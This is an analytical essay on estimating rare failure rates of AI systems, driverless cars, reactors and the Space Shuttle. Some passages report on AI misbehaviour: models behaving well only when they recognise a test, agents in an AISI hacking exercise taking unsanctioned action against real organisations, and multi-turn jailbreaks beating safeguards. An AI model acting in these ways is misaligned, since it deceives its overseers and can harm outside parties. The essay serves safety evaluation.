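But a car doesn't usually crash because of one bad image. A more realistic conversion multiplies three quantities: how many dangerous encounters the car has per hour, how likely the classifier is to miss the danger for the whole encounter, and how likely it is that nothing else prevents the harm. Say that somebody steps in front of the car once in 10 hours, that the classifier completely misses 1 such person in 10,000, and that the radar then fails to stop the car 1 time in 100. The failure rate is

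$$0.1 \times 0.0001 \times 0.01 = 10^{-7} \text{ per hour},$$

or once in 10 million hours. If the camera takes 20 images of each person and the errors are independent, the chance of missing somebody in all of them is $0.05^{20}$, roughly 1 in $10^{26}$, and the classifier would almost never cause a crash. So a 5% error rate per image is compatible with 1,800 dangerous failures an hour and with practically none. An ImageNet score contains none of the three quantities. It also counts mistakes that hardly matter to a driver, such as confusing two breeds of dog.

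The comparison therefore can't measure the gap, but the committee's practical advice doesn't depend on it. The committee wants designers to expect substantial perception errors and build systems that can cope with them. In this example, a second sensor that failed 1 time in 1,000 would make the car ten times safer without any improvement in the classifier.

### Certifying a bound with RoMA and gRoMA

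Levy and Perl propose two methods, RoMA and gRoMA, for the statistical check they want regulators to require. Levy helped develop both methods, which require no knowledge of the model's internal workings.

RoMA estimates how likely a small random change to one input is to make a classifier give the wrong answer. The tester starts with, say, a photograph of a pedestrian, decides how large the changes may be, and generates many randomly altered copies. The classifier assigns a confidence score to each possible label, and for every copy the tester records the highest score that any wrong label received. The tester then uses the Anderson-Darling test to check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. If they don't, the tester rescales them with a Box-Cox transformation and checks again. Once the scores fit, the tester calculates how much of the curve lies above the level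 at which the classifier would choose the wrong label.

For example, a wrong label's scores on 1,000 altered copies of an image might have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.05, while the model chooses that label only at 0.5 or above. That threshold is six standard deviations above the mean, and only about one billionth of a normal curve lies that far out. The tester might therefore estimate a failure rate of one in a billion. By the rule of three, 1,000 results without a failure support only an upper bound of 3 in 1,000. The lower estimate depends on assuming that the scores still follow a normal curve far beyond any the tester has seen.

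That assumption can be false without the sample showing it. Suppose that 1 altered copy in 10,000 confuses the classifier completely. There is a 90% chance that the 1,000 sampled copies include none of these, in which case the scores look normal and the calculated risk is 100,000 times too low. Levy and Perl acknowledge that random sampling may miss a narrow region of catastrophic errors, which would lead to an unsafe system being certified.

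gRoMA extends the result from one photograph to a whole category. The tester draws a random set of pedestrian photographs, applies RoMA to each one that the classifier gets right, and averages the results. Hoeffding's inequality, a theorem about averages of random samples, then limits how far this average is likely to be from the average for the whole category. Because the method skips photographs that the classifier gets wrong from the start, those errors need a separate count.

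Hoeffding's inequality makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it needs very large samples to give a narrow margin. For a margin $m$ at 99% confidence, the number of photographs is

$$n = \frac{\ln 100}{2m^2}.$$

A margin of one percentage point takes about 23,000 photographs, and a margin of one in a billion takes $2.3 \times 10^{18}$. A computer processing a million photographs a second would need about 73,000 years to get through that many. Levy and Perl say that a developer can calculate the sample size for a limit of one in a billion in advance, but they don't report that size, which is large enough to rule the method out at that level. Their example of a car's emergency brake explains the procedure but includes no measured failure rate. It also sets the limit per hour of operation, while RoMA gives a probability per altered image, so the tester would still need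 the conversion above.

The evidence for RoMA's accuracy comes from failure rates much higher than one in a billion. On small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, its estimates were within 1% of exact calculations. On language models whose input contained random typing errors, the scores often failed the normality check even after rescaling, so the formal guarantee did not apply. The estimates were still close. In one case, RoMA estimated that the model handled 94.44% of altered inputs correctly, and the true figure was 94.61%. That accuracy is useful for a system that fails on about 5% of inputs, but the error of 0.17 percentage points is more than a million times larger than a failure rate of one in a billion.

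When the normality check fails, Levy and Perl suggest certifying a neighbouring set of changes that passes, such as swapping words for others with a similar meaning. The certificate would then not cover typing errors, even if users make them often. It would not cover deliberate attacks either, because both methods deal only with random changes.

### Forecasting rare answers from a small sample

A language model may refuse a request 99 times and comply the next time. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability that the model gives a bad answer to each prompt, which they call the elicitation probability. A tester who runs 1,000 prompts once each may see only refusals, but the elicitation probabilities can show that the model was much more likely to give a bad answer to some of those prompts than to others.

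The team, most of them at Anthropic, found that the highest of these probabilities rise in a regular way as the number of prompts grows. To make a forecast, they rank the prompts, take the ten worst, fit a straight line on a suitable logarithmic scale and extend it. The following invented figures show the pattern:

| Share of prompts at least this bad | Chance of a bad answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
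| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 million | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |

The number of zeros halves with each step, so a developer who tested 1,000 prompts could learn that a release receiving 100,000 would probably include a prompt that works 1 time in 10. Nobody could measure a chance of 1 in 100 million by asking repeatedly, so in most experiments Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one particular answer directly from the model.

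They checked the forecasts against larger sets of prompts that asked for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the worst elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was about a factor of 50, so some forecasts missed badly. A smaller and more realistic experiment sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

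Jones and colleagues compared their method with a simpler one that fits a normal curve to all the prompts' scores, on the same logarithmic scale, and uses the curve to estimate the extremes. The simpler method underestimated the worst probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for theirs. RoMA also fits a normal curve to all its scores, but it measures something else on other kinds of model, so the result doesn't carry over directly. The result is still a reason to distrust estimates of extreme values from a curve fitted mostly to ordinary ones.

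They also found that the total risk can be high when no single prompt is dangerous. If 100,000 prompts each have a 1 in 50,000 chance of a bad answer, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{50{,}000}\right)^{100{,}000} \approx 86\%.$$

Such forecasts are more useful to developers than another thousand refusals because they can reveal weaknesses before a release, but they are much weaker as evidence of a very low failure rate. The experiments covered releases at most 1,000 times larger than the test, while developers' models handle billions of requests a day. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to continue at that scale but have not checked. They also drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source, which a developer can rarely do.

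### Why tests may not represent use

All these calculations assume that the tests are a fair sample of the inputs the system will receive. Suppose a language model answers 3 million test prompts without a failure, which would support a failure rate of at most 1 in a million. If 1 real request in 1,000 is of a kind that the tests left out, and the model fails on 1% of those, its true failure rate is 1 in 100,000. That is ten times the bound, and testing another 3 million prompts from the same source would not reveal the problem.

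The National Academies committee explains that it is hard to say what an image data set leaves out. Measured pixel by pixel, every photograph is far from every other, so there is no obvious boundary between familiar and new images. For text, Levy and Perl cite work by Gabriel Stanovsky and others in which small changes to the format of a harmful request, with the meaning unchanged, switched leading models between refusing and complying in 5% to 20% of cases. Testing with only one format could therefore give a very precise but wrong estimate of the overall failure rate.

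An adversary looks for requests that cause failures rather than drawing them at random. The National Academies committee shows a photograph of a school bus that an image classifier labels as an ostrich after somebody alters its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. A random test might need trillions of images to find such an alteration, but an attacker can calculate it and then use it every time. The failure rate may stay very low in ordinary use while approaching 100% under attack. A tester therefore has to measure how much effort an attack takes, and that effort can fall when somebody invents a better method.

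A long conversation can be harmful even when each question in it seems harmless and the user is not a sophisticated attacker. According to Business Standard, Anthropic's paper of 13 November 2026 gives the example of a user who presents a romance scam as help for a recently widowed relative looking for a financially secure partner. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, also reports the company's warning that test results can depend on whether a question is multiple-choice and on the order of the answers.

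The available figures don't support using a fixed factor to correct single-prompt results. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports a comparison of 15 models, some of which newer versions have since replaced. Cisco sent them about 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 attacks that developed over a conversation. The attackers' success rate against Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18% with single prompts to 73% in conversations, and against GPT-5.4 from a few per cent to nearly 25%. The rates for Amazon's Nova models fell in conversations, where one of them had the lowest rate of any model, about 8%. Turning on the reasoning mode of Grok 4.1 Fast roughly halved its rate of 88%. A test result therefore applies only to the configuration and style of attack tested, and a customer who changes either needs a new test.

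A model that recognises tests poses a harder problem, since it may behave well only because it is being tested. Suppose a model recognises 99 tests in 100 and always behaves well in those. Of 3 million clean results, only 30,000 are evidence of how it behaves elsewhere, and they support a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in a million. Testers can count how often a model mentions that it may be in a test, but it may notice without mentioning it. A model might also misbehave only when it is confident that nobody will catch it, and testers can hardly create that situation while they are watching.

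Developers respond that their tests would probably catch a model with dangerous tendencies. Anthropic, for instance, concluded with moderate confidence that its model Mythos Preview had no unknown tendencies that would increase the risk. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that the existing evidence doesn't strongly support such claims. Part of that evidence comes from auditing games, in which one team trains a hidden flaw into a model and another team tries to find it. The rule of three applies to these games as well. Auditors who found the flaw in ten games out of ten could still be missing as many as 26% of such flaws, since at that miss rate they would have about a 5% chance ($0.74^{10}$) of succeeding in all ten. This bound applies only to flaws like the planted ones, and a flaw that arises by accident in training may be harder to find.

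## Failure rates measured in use

A record of real use avoids the problem of unrepresentative tests because it covers the inputs that people actually give the system. Calculating a failure rate from that record requires defining what counts as a failure, finding every failure, and measuring how much people used the system.

A crash count can mislead without the number of miles driven. According to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026), Alphabet's driverless taxi company Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024, 219 in 2025 and 186 in 2026 by early October. Its driverless mileage in Los Angeles grew faster, from about 5 million miles in 2024 to about 62 million between January 2025 and June 2026. That makes nearly 14 crashes per million miles in 2024 and at most 6.5 since then, so the rate fell by about half while the yearly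 count tripled. Part of the fall may be due to a rule change in June 2025, when the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, stopped requiring reports of many very minor collisions.

Driverless cars probably still have the best field data of any AI application. NHTSA has required companies to report crashes since 2021, and Waymo voluntarily publishes its mileage. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, note that other operators release very limited mileage figures or none, and that no national rule requires them to publish mileage.

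### How many miles would be enough

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research institute RAND, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers. They started from the 32,719 people who died on American roads in 2013, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet could support a rate no higher than that, with 95% confidence, after

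$$\frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. Google's project, which later became Waymo, then had 55 cars and had covered 1.3 million miles.

A real fleet will eventually have a fatal crash, which raises the number of miles needed. Kalra and Paddock calculated that cars with 20% fewer deaths than human drivers would need 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference. Larger improvements are easier to detect, so cars with 80% fewer deaths would need roughly half a billion miles. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so 3.9 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate of reported injuries.

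Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving before release, and they recommended simulation, pilot studies and regulations that change as evidence arrives. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) adds that it might be impossible to gauge the cars' safety accurately until a great many were on the road. Statistical proof about deaths can therefore come only from use, so a requirement to provide it before use cannot be met.

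### Waymo's record

By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its cars had about 180 crashes in which somebody reported an injury. The company estimates that human drivers would have had about 1,020 over the same distance in the same areas, so Waymo had 82% fewer. The 95% interval for that reduction is roughly 79% to 85%, accounting only for chance.

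The reduction varies considerably with the type of crash:

| Injury crashes by type | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 |

Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes that cause serious injury or death, or about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. With so few crashes, the interval is wider, from about 85% to 99%. The count may also be incomplete, because Waymo lists a case as "unknown" until it obtains the police report.

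In 2025 Waymo's researchers published a peer-reviewed comparison over 56.7 million miles. Waymo's summary gives similar reductions, including 96% for injury crashes at intersections and 92% for crashes that injured pedestrians. The agreement suggests the rate has held steady as the fleet grew, but Waymo produced both results using nearly the same method.

Teoh and colleagues offer a more independent check, in a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund. They read reports on 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. They answered yes or maybe for only 22%. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million, which is 68% lower (interval 60% to 75%) than the human rate of 4.06. The sample is too small for some finer comparisons. For example, Waymo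 had three crashes with cyclists, which is consistent with a rate anywhere from about a third of the human rate to nearly four times it.

These figures include crashes regardless of who caused them. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* covers 78 Waymo crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag between August 2025 and March 2026. In 48, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Counting only crashes Waymo caused would make the company look better, but somebody would have to decide who was at fault, often from a report Waymo wrote.

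The count can also leave out harm to which a Waymo contributed. In one case, a Waymo stopped in a lane of a San Francisco freeway, and a driver going around it hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Waymo's comparison would exclude this crash because it includes only crashes in which something touched the Waymo, to match the way police record human crashes, and only those on surface streets.

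Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough to compare deaths, and a rough calculation supports that. Human drivers in the areas Teoh and colleagues studied were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles. At that rate, they would have been involved in about six over Waymo's 271.3 million. The Los Angeles Times describes two fatal crashes involving a driverless Waymo before July 2026 and a third in August, and says Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them. If that list is complete, a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer with probability

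$$e^{-6}\left(1 + 6 + \frac{6^2}{2}\right) \approx 6\%.$$

With three, the probability would have been 15%. The record therefore suggests that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer fatal crashes, but more driving is needed to be confident.

### Which human drivers to compare with

The human rate is much less certain than Waymo's mileage. These are two estimates for injury crashes in San Francisco, per million miles:

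| Source | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Teoh and colleagues, to 2024 | 0.31 | 1.27 | 76% |

The two human rates differ by a factor of five. Waymo starts from police records and adds the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates go unreported, which multiplies the rate by about 1.5. It also gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and have more crashes. Teoh and colleagues use the whole urban area. Instead of adding unreported crashes, they remove the Waymo crashes that an ordinary driver would probably not have reported.

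Either approach is reasonable if the researcher applies the same definition to both sides. But comparing Waymo's own 0.67 with the other study's 1.27 would show a reduction of only 47%, because the first figure includes minor injuries that the second leaves out. Researchers can also confuse crashes with crashed vehicles. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one in 100. In 2022 American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. A fleet operator counts its own vehicles, so the second figure is the right comparison.

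The comparison also depends on which human drivers are used as the benchmark. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Kalra and Paddock cite a figure that 41% of fatal crashes involve drunk driving. If drunk drivers cover only a small share of all miles, sober drivers have about 59% of the average death rate, and a car that halved the average would be only about 15% safer than a sober driver. Waymo would like to compare its cars with attentive, sober drivers, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive.

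The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo studied insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers overall. The reduction was only slightly smaller, at 90%, when compared with drivers of recent models, which have better safety equipment.

Driverless cars may also have fewer injury crashes because some of them are empty. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an unoccupied vehicle. Somebody was injured in 28% of the more serious driverless crashes and in 66% of comparable crashes of human-driven cars, and Jang attributes about 42% of that gap to the empty cars. Waymo replies that its count includes people outside the car, and that airbags go off whether or not anybody is inside. Crashes that set off an airbag fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes. This is good evidence that empty cars don't explain most of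 the improvement, though they probably explain some of it.

Jang's preprint also gives a reason for caution about crash reports, which the operators write. Jang used a language model to extract facts from the reports. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the driverless car had struck the other party, but the model's output based on the written account matched this in only seven.

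None of these benchmarks establishes how safe a driverless car should be. Teoh and colleagues point out that having fewer crashes than human drivers does not by itself make a car safe, and Waymo says much the same. Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether a new version is ready, and treats the crash record as a later check on that decision.

### What a software update changes

A changed system strictly needs a new count, but Waymo combines the data from all its software versions because splitting the record would leave too few crashes in each part. It says that researchers do the same with other safety technology, even combining data on automatic brakes from different manufacturers. Waymo drove more than four-fifths of the miles in 2025 or later, so the total mostly reflects recent software.

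The combined rate summarizes the service so far well, but it can hide a bad update. If a new version had twice the usual rate of injury crashes and drove 5 million miles before anybody noticed, it would cause three or four extra crashes, barely changing the total of about 180. Because the whole fleet runs similar software, a fault can also reach thousands of cars at once, unlike one person's bad driving habits.

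Waymo's school bus incidents show that an update can fail to remove a hazard. The company issued a software fix after some of its cars drove past school buses that were stopped with their lights flashing. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles in November 2026. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said the fix was fully in place.

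Those reports show that the fix did not eliminate the problem, but not whether it helped, because the fleet was growing and nobody has published how often its cars met a stopped school bus. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, so these incidents would not appear in the crash rate, and a regulator that looked only at crashes would not learn of the hazard until a car hit a child.

### Why incident databases give no rate

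For general-purpose AI, the most accessible records are public databases of incidents. The AI Incident Database, to which anyone can submit reports, held 1,200 incidents in October 2025. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, explain that such a total mixes three quantities:

$$\text{incidents listed} = \text{failure rate} \times \text{amount of use} \times \text{share reported}.$$

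An incident database alone isn't enough to tell whether the failure rate has changed. If the number of listed incidents doubles in a year while AI use quadruples and the share of failures reported stays the same, the failure rate has halved. If the reported share instead halves, the failure rate is unchanged. Press attention can change the reported share within weeks.

Driverless cars give an idea of how much an incident database built largely on press coverage misses. One such database held 75 incidents involving them from July 2014 to February 2025, while Teoh and colleagues counted 977 in mandatory reports covering three and a half years. Most of these were minor, so the database would be expected to miss them, but minor failures are often the first sign of a serious one.

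Abraham and colleagues had to improvise a measure of use for deepfakes, which are AI-generated fake images and recordings. They counted how many users of the code-sharing site GitHub had bookmarked eight deepfake programs, and halved the value of each bookmark every two years. This may roughly track the spread of the software, but it doesn't measure how many deepfakes people made. The team therefore proposes that experts use the data to classify a type of incident as, for example, rare or rapidly expanding. Such classifications could help a government decide where to look first, but they would not give an engineer a base rate.

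### Ten runs out of 122

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published data from which anybody can calculate a rate. AISI's *Incident Report*, from August 2026, covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In 10 runs, an AI agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI found no resulting real-world harm. The rate is

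$$\frac{10}{122} \approx 8.2\% \text{ of runs},$$

with a 95% interval from about 4.0% to 14.6%. That calculation assumes independent runs. In fact some runs influenced later ones, so the real uncertainty is greater.

The data meet all three requirements. AISI defined the failure, reviewed the full set of runs with automated scans and expert readers, and knew the total number of runs. It also reported 19 separate actions, so counting actions instead of runs would give a rate of 0.16 actions per run.

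The average of 8.2% describes none of the models well:

| Model | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 3% | 0.1% to 15% |
| The other five models together | 0 of 44 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

If AISI had used Mythos 5 for every run, the same behaviour would have produced about 26 such runs instead of 10. An average over several models is a useful base rate only for someone who plans to use the same mix of models.

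These rates also don't apply to ordinary use. To measure the most the models could do, AISI gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. The task was a hacking challenge. In some runs, an error in the instructions made success within the rules appear impossible, but agents also overstepped in some runs without that error. AISI says the public can't buy the models in these configurations, and that it can't yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

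To convert the test rate into a field rate, one would need to know how often people set comparable tasks and how often the safeguards fail. Suppose that 1 task in 1,000 is comparable and that the safeguards fail 1 time in 100. The rate in ordinary use would then be

$$0.082 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{100} \approx 8 \times 10^{-7},$$

or about 80 incidents in every 100 million tasks. Both assumptions are invented, and changing either by a factor of ten changes the answer by the same factor. What the test does establish is that the behaviour can occur, and that under these conditions it was common enough to appear in a small sample.

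### What developers would have to publish

A developer could measure a field rate by drawing a random sample of real conversations or tasks and checking each one. If it found 20 failures in 100,000 conversations, the estimate would be 1 in 5,000, with an interval from about 1 in 8,200 to 1 in 3,200. But if its checks caught only half the failures, the true rate would be nearer 1 in 2,500, which is outside that interval. So the developer would also have to measure how many failures it misses, for instance by planting known failures in the sample. Even a careful reader would miss some harms, such as bad medical advice that seems sensible and hurts somebody a month later.

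For outsiders to use the result, the developer would have to publish its definition of a failure, the number of tasks it checked, the number of failures it found, and the share of failures its method misses. It would have to report these separately for each model version and kind of use, and state which safeguards were on. It could do all this without publishing anyone's conversations. An independent auditor could check the sample, as Teoh and colleagues could check Waymo's crashes against federal records.

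Developers have some failure rates from real use. In a December 2026 study, OpenAI compared how models responded to warnings in tests and in real use, so it can measure at least one kind of behaviour in the field. OpenAI's regular incident reports don't include a rate. Waymo publishes its mileage and enough detail about its crashes for other researchers to recalculate its rates, and it is reasonable to ask the same of AI developers.

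Even a full set of figures would be of limited use for measuring the rarest failures. Finding no failures in a sample of 100,000 conversations supports the claim that the failure rate is at most 3 in 100,000. At a billion conversations a day, that rate would still allow 30,000 failures daily. A developer can lower the bound by checking a larger sample, but a sample of ordinary conversations is unlikely to include a kind of catastrophe that has never happened.

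## Estimating the rate of disasters that have not happened

When American regulators asked in the early 1970s how often a large commercial reactor's core would melt, they had almost no accidents to count, but they had records for pumps, valves and diesel generators. Engineers in that position describe the disaster as a combination of ordinary failures, estimate how often each one happens, and multiply the estimates.

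### Fault trees and event trees

An event tree starts with something going wrong and follows what happens next, with a branch wherever a safeguard might work or fail. Take a reactor, with invented figures. A coolant pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, the emergency cooling fails on 1 occasion in 100, and the operators then fail to find another source of water 1 time in 10. The branch on which everything fails has a rate of

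$$0.001 \times 0.01 \times 0.1 = 10^{-6} \text{ per year},$$

or one melted core in a million years.

The 1 in 100 chance that the emergency cooling fails comes from a fault tree, which works backwards from a failure to its causes. The cooling fails if both pumps fail or if their power supply does. Each pump fails to start 1 time in 20, so both fail 1 time in 400 if their failures are independent. If the power supply fails 3 times in 400, the total is about 4 in 400, or 1 in 100.

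The inputs differ greatly in quality. Plants have started pumps many thousands of times, so engineers know the pump failure rate well. Pipe breaks are rarer, and few crews have been observed improvising during a real emergency, so the 1 in 10 figure for crew failure is largely expert judgement. If crews fail half the time, meltdowns would be five times as frequent. The total also leaves out any path to disaster that the analysts didn't think of, an objection Leveson raises.

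### What the nuclear record can test

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first large-scale use of both fault trees and event trees. Its analysts examined two American plants and estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

The world's power reactors have since run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so at that rate one accident would be expected. There have been three that severely damaged a core: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. That is about one in 6,700 reactor-years, three times the estimate. But three events are very few. If the true average is one, chance alone produces three or more with probability

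$$1 - e^{-1}\left(1 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\right) \approx 8\%.$$

The 95% interval for the observed rate runs from about 1 in 32,000 to 1 in 2,300, so it includes the 1975 estimate.

The answer also depends on what one counts. Adding the smaller fuel melt at Saint-Laurent in France in 1980 lowers the probability to 2%. Counting melted reactors instead of accidents gives five, because three cores melted at Fukushima, but one tsunami caused all three. Chernobyl's reactor had a very different design from the two plants in the study. American reactors alone have had one such accident in about 5,000 reactor-years, compared with the 0.25 implied by the estimate. If the estimate were correct, the chance of at least one accident in that time would be 22%.

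Fifty years of operation suggest, but do not prove, that the estimate was too low for the world's reactors. They also show that it wasn't wrong by a factor of 100, which few people could have said with confidence in 1975. In 1978, a review panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that it could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but that the analysts had greatly understated their uncertainty.

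A fault tree can also direct attention to the right weakness even when its estimate of the total risk is several times too high or too low. The analysts had found that small leaks and human mistakes contributed more to the risk than the large pipe break that designers had concentrated on. Both occurred at Three Mile Island, where a valve stuck open and the operators, misreading their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling.

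### The Space Shuttle

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger in 1986. He reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100 (working engineers) to 1 in 100,000 (management). At management's estimate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 274 years and expected to lose one.

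NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles. If the risk per flight were 1 in 100, two or more losses would happen 39% of the time, but at management's figure of 1 in 100,000, they would happen less than once in a million such programmes. Counting Challenger is slightly unfair to management, because Feynman collected the figures after that loss and because of it. But Columbia was lost in 2003, during the 110 flights after Challenger, and at management's figure the chance of a loss in those flights was only 1 in 900.

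The record therefore rules out management's estimate, but it doesn't prove that the engineers were exactly right. A risk of 1 in 50 fits two losses in 135 flights just as well. The risk also changed over time. NASA later estimated that it had been roughly 1 in 10 on the earliest flights.

Before the Challenger disaster, the shuttle's flight record could not have shown whether engineers or management had the better estimate of its risk. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss, which had a 79% chance of happening at the engineers' rate of 1 in 100 and was almost certain at management's rate of 1 in 100,000. By the rule of three, those flights could show only that the risk was probably below about 1 in 8 per flight. The record of other rockets could have helped. Feynman described a range safety officer who had found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, or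 about 1 in 24. Allowing for better inspection and mature designs, Feynman thought a rate somewhat below 1 in 100 might be achievable, but probably not 1 in 1,000. This rough base rate came from rockets that differed from the shuttle, but it was much closer to the shuttle's actual risk than management's estimate was.

### When safeguards fail together

Many very low estimates come from multiplying safeguards. Suppose that three safeguards each fail once in 100 demands. If they are independent, all three fail together once in a million. Now let 5% of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that defeats the other two as well. The chance that all three fail is

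$$0.05 \times 0.01 + (0.95 \times 0.01)^3 \approx 0.0005,$$

or 5 in 10,000, which is 500 times higher. Almost all of it comes from the first term. A fourth safeguard with the same weakness would barely change the answer, while halving the shared failures would halve the risk. To get back to one in a million, engineers would have to cut the shared causes to less than 1 failure in 10,000.

Fukushima shows how wrong a calculation can be when it assumes that failures are independent. The tsunami left only one of the plant's 13 emergency diesel generators working. If each generator independently failed 1 time in 100, the chance of losing 12 would be about 1 in 10^23. Engineers therefore separately estimate the fraction of failures that share a cause, often at 1% to 10% for similar equipment, and try to reduce it by using different designs, power supplies and locations.

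An AI system's safeguards might be a model trained to refuse dangerous requests, a filter that checks each request, and a monitor that reads the answers. These could fail together for several reasons. All three interpret text, so wording that gets a dangerous request past one may also get it past the others. They may also be built on the same base model or trained on the same examples. A restriction on network access shares fewer of these weaknesses, though someone with a stolen administrator account could disable it along with the other safeguards.

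There is some evidence that different AI models make the same mistakes. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, far more often than by chance. More accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. The questions were not attacks on safeguards, so the 60% can't be used as the shared fraction in the calculation above, but the finding does make independence a poor default assumption.

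Developers could measure the shared fraction without waiting for a disaster. Suppose three safeguards each stop 99% of attacks, and a tester runs 10,000 attacks against all of them. The expected number of attacks that get past all three is 0.01 if the safeguards fail independently, and five if the shared fraction is 5%. The tester could easily tell these cases apart for known kinds of attack, though new kinds might still defeat all three safeguards. The tester would have to record what each safeguard did with every attack, because three separate success rates don't show whether the safeguards missed the same attacks.

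### Risk models for cyberattacks

Researchers have begun to build similar trees for people who misuse AI because, according to Jackson and colleagues, the code of practice for the EU's AI Act asks developers of the most advanced models to estimate and model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods but doesn't define them.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by governments. They followed six steps: choose the scenarios, break each one into its parts, estimate the harm without AI, pick test scores that indicate what an AI model can do, ask experts how a given score would change each part, and combine the answers. Each scenario has four factors:

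$$\text{yearly harm} = \text{attackers} \times \text{attempts each} \times \text{chance of success} \times \text{damage per success}.$$

Modest increases in each factor can multiply into a large increase in harm. If AI raises all four factors by half, the harm grows by a factor of $1.5^4$, or about five. Errors in the estimates multiply too. Suppose an expert may be wrong by a factor of two on each estimate. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of about four. If the expert is too pessimistic by a factor of two on all four, the product is 16 times too high.

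Murray and colleagues used Monte Carlo simulation to express this uncertainty. A computer draws a value for each factor from one expert's range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times with different experts. The spread of the results shows how much the experts' uncertainty about the factors affects the final estimate.

Only nine of the 43 cybersecurity specialists the team approached agreed to take part. They covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, and the full set of questions for it required 50 estimates per person in each of two rounds. One participant gave a figure that was a third of the starting value without AI, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Even so, this procedure was more careful than asking each expert for one overall number, because readers can see which estimates look doubtful.

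For the other eight scenarios, the team had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts. Where the two groups could be compared, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their figures for numbers of attackers, attempts or damage were up to 70% lower. Their estimate of the total added risk could be more than ten times smaller. Neither group's estimates could be checked against a known answer. Jackson and colleagues also point out that using AI to estimate the danger of AI is circular.

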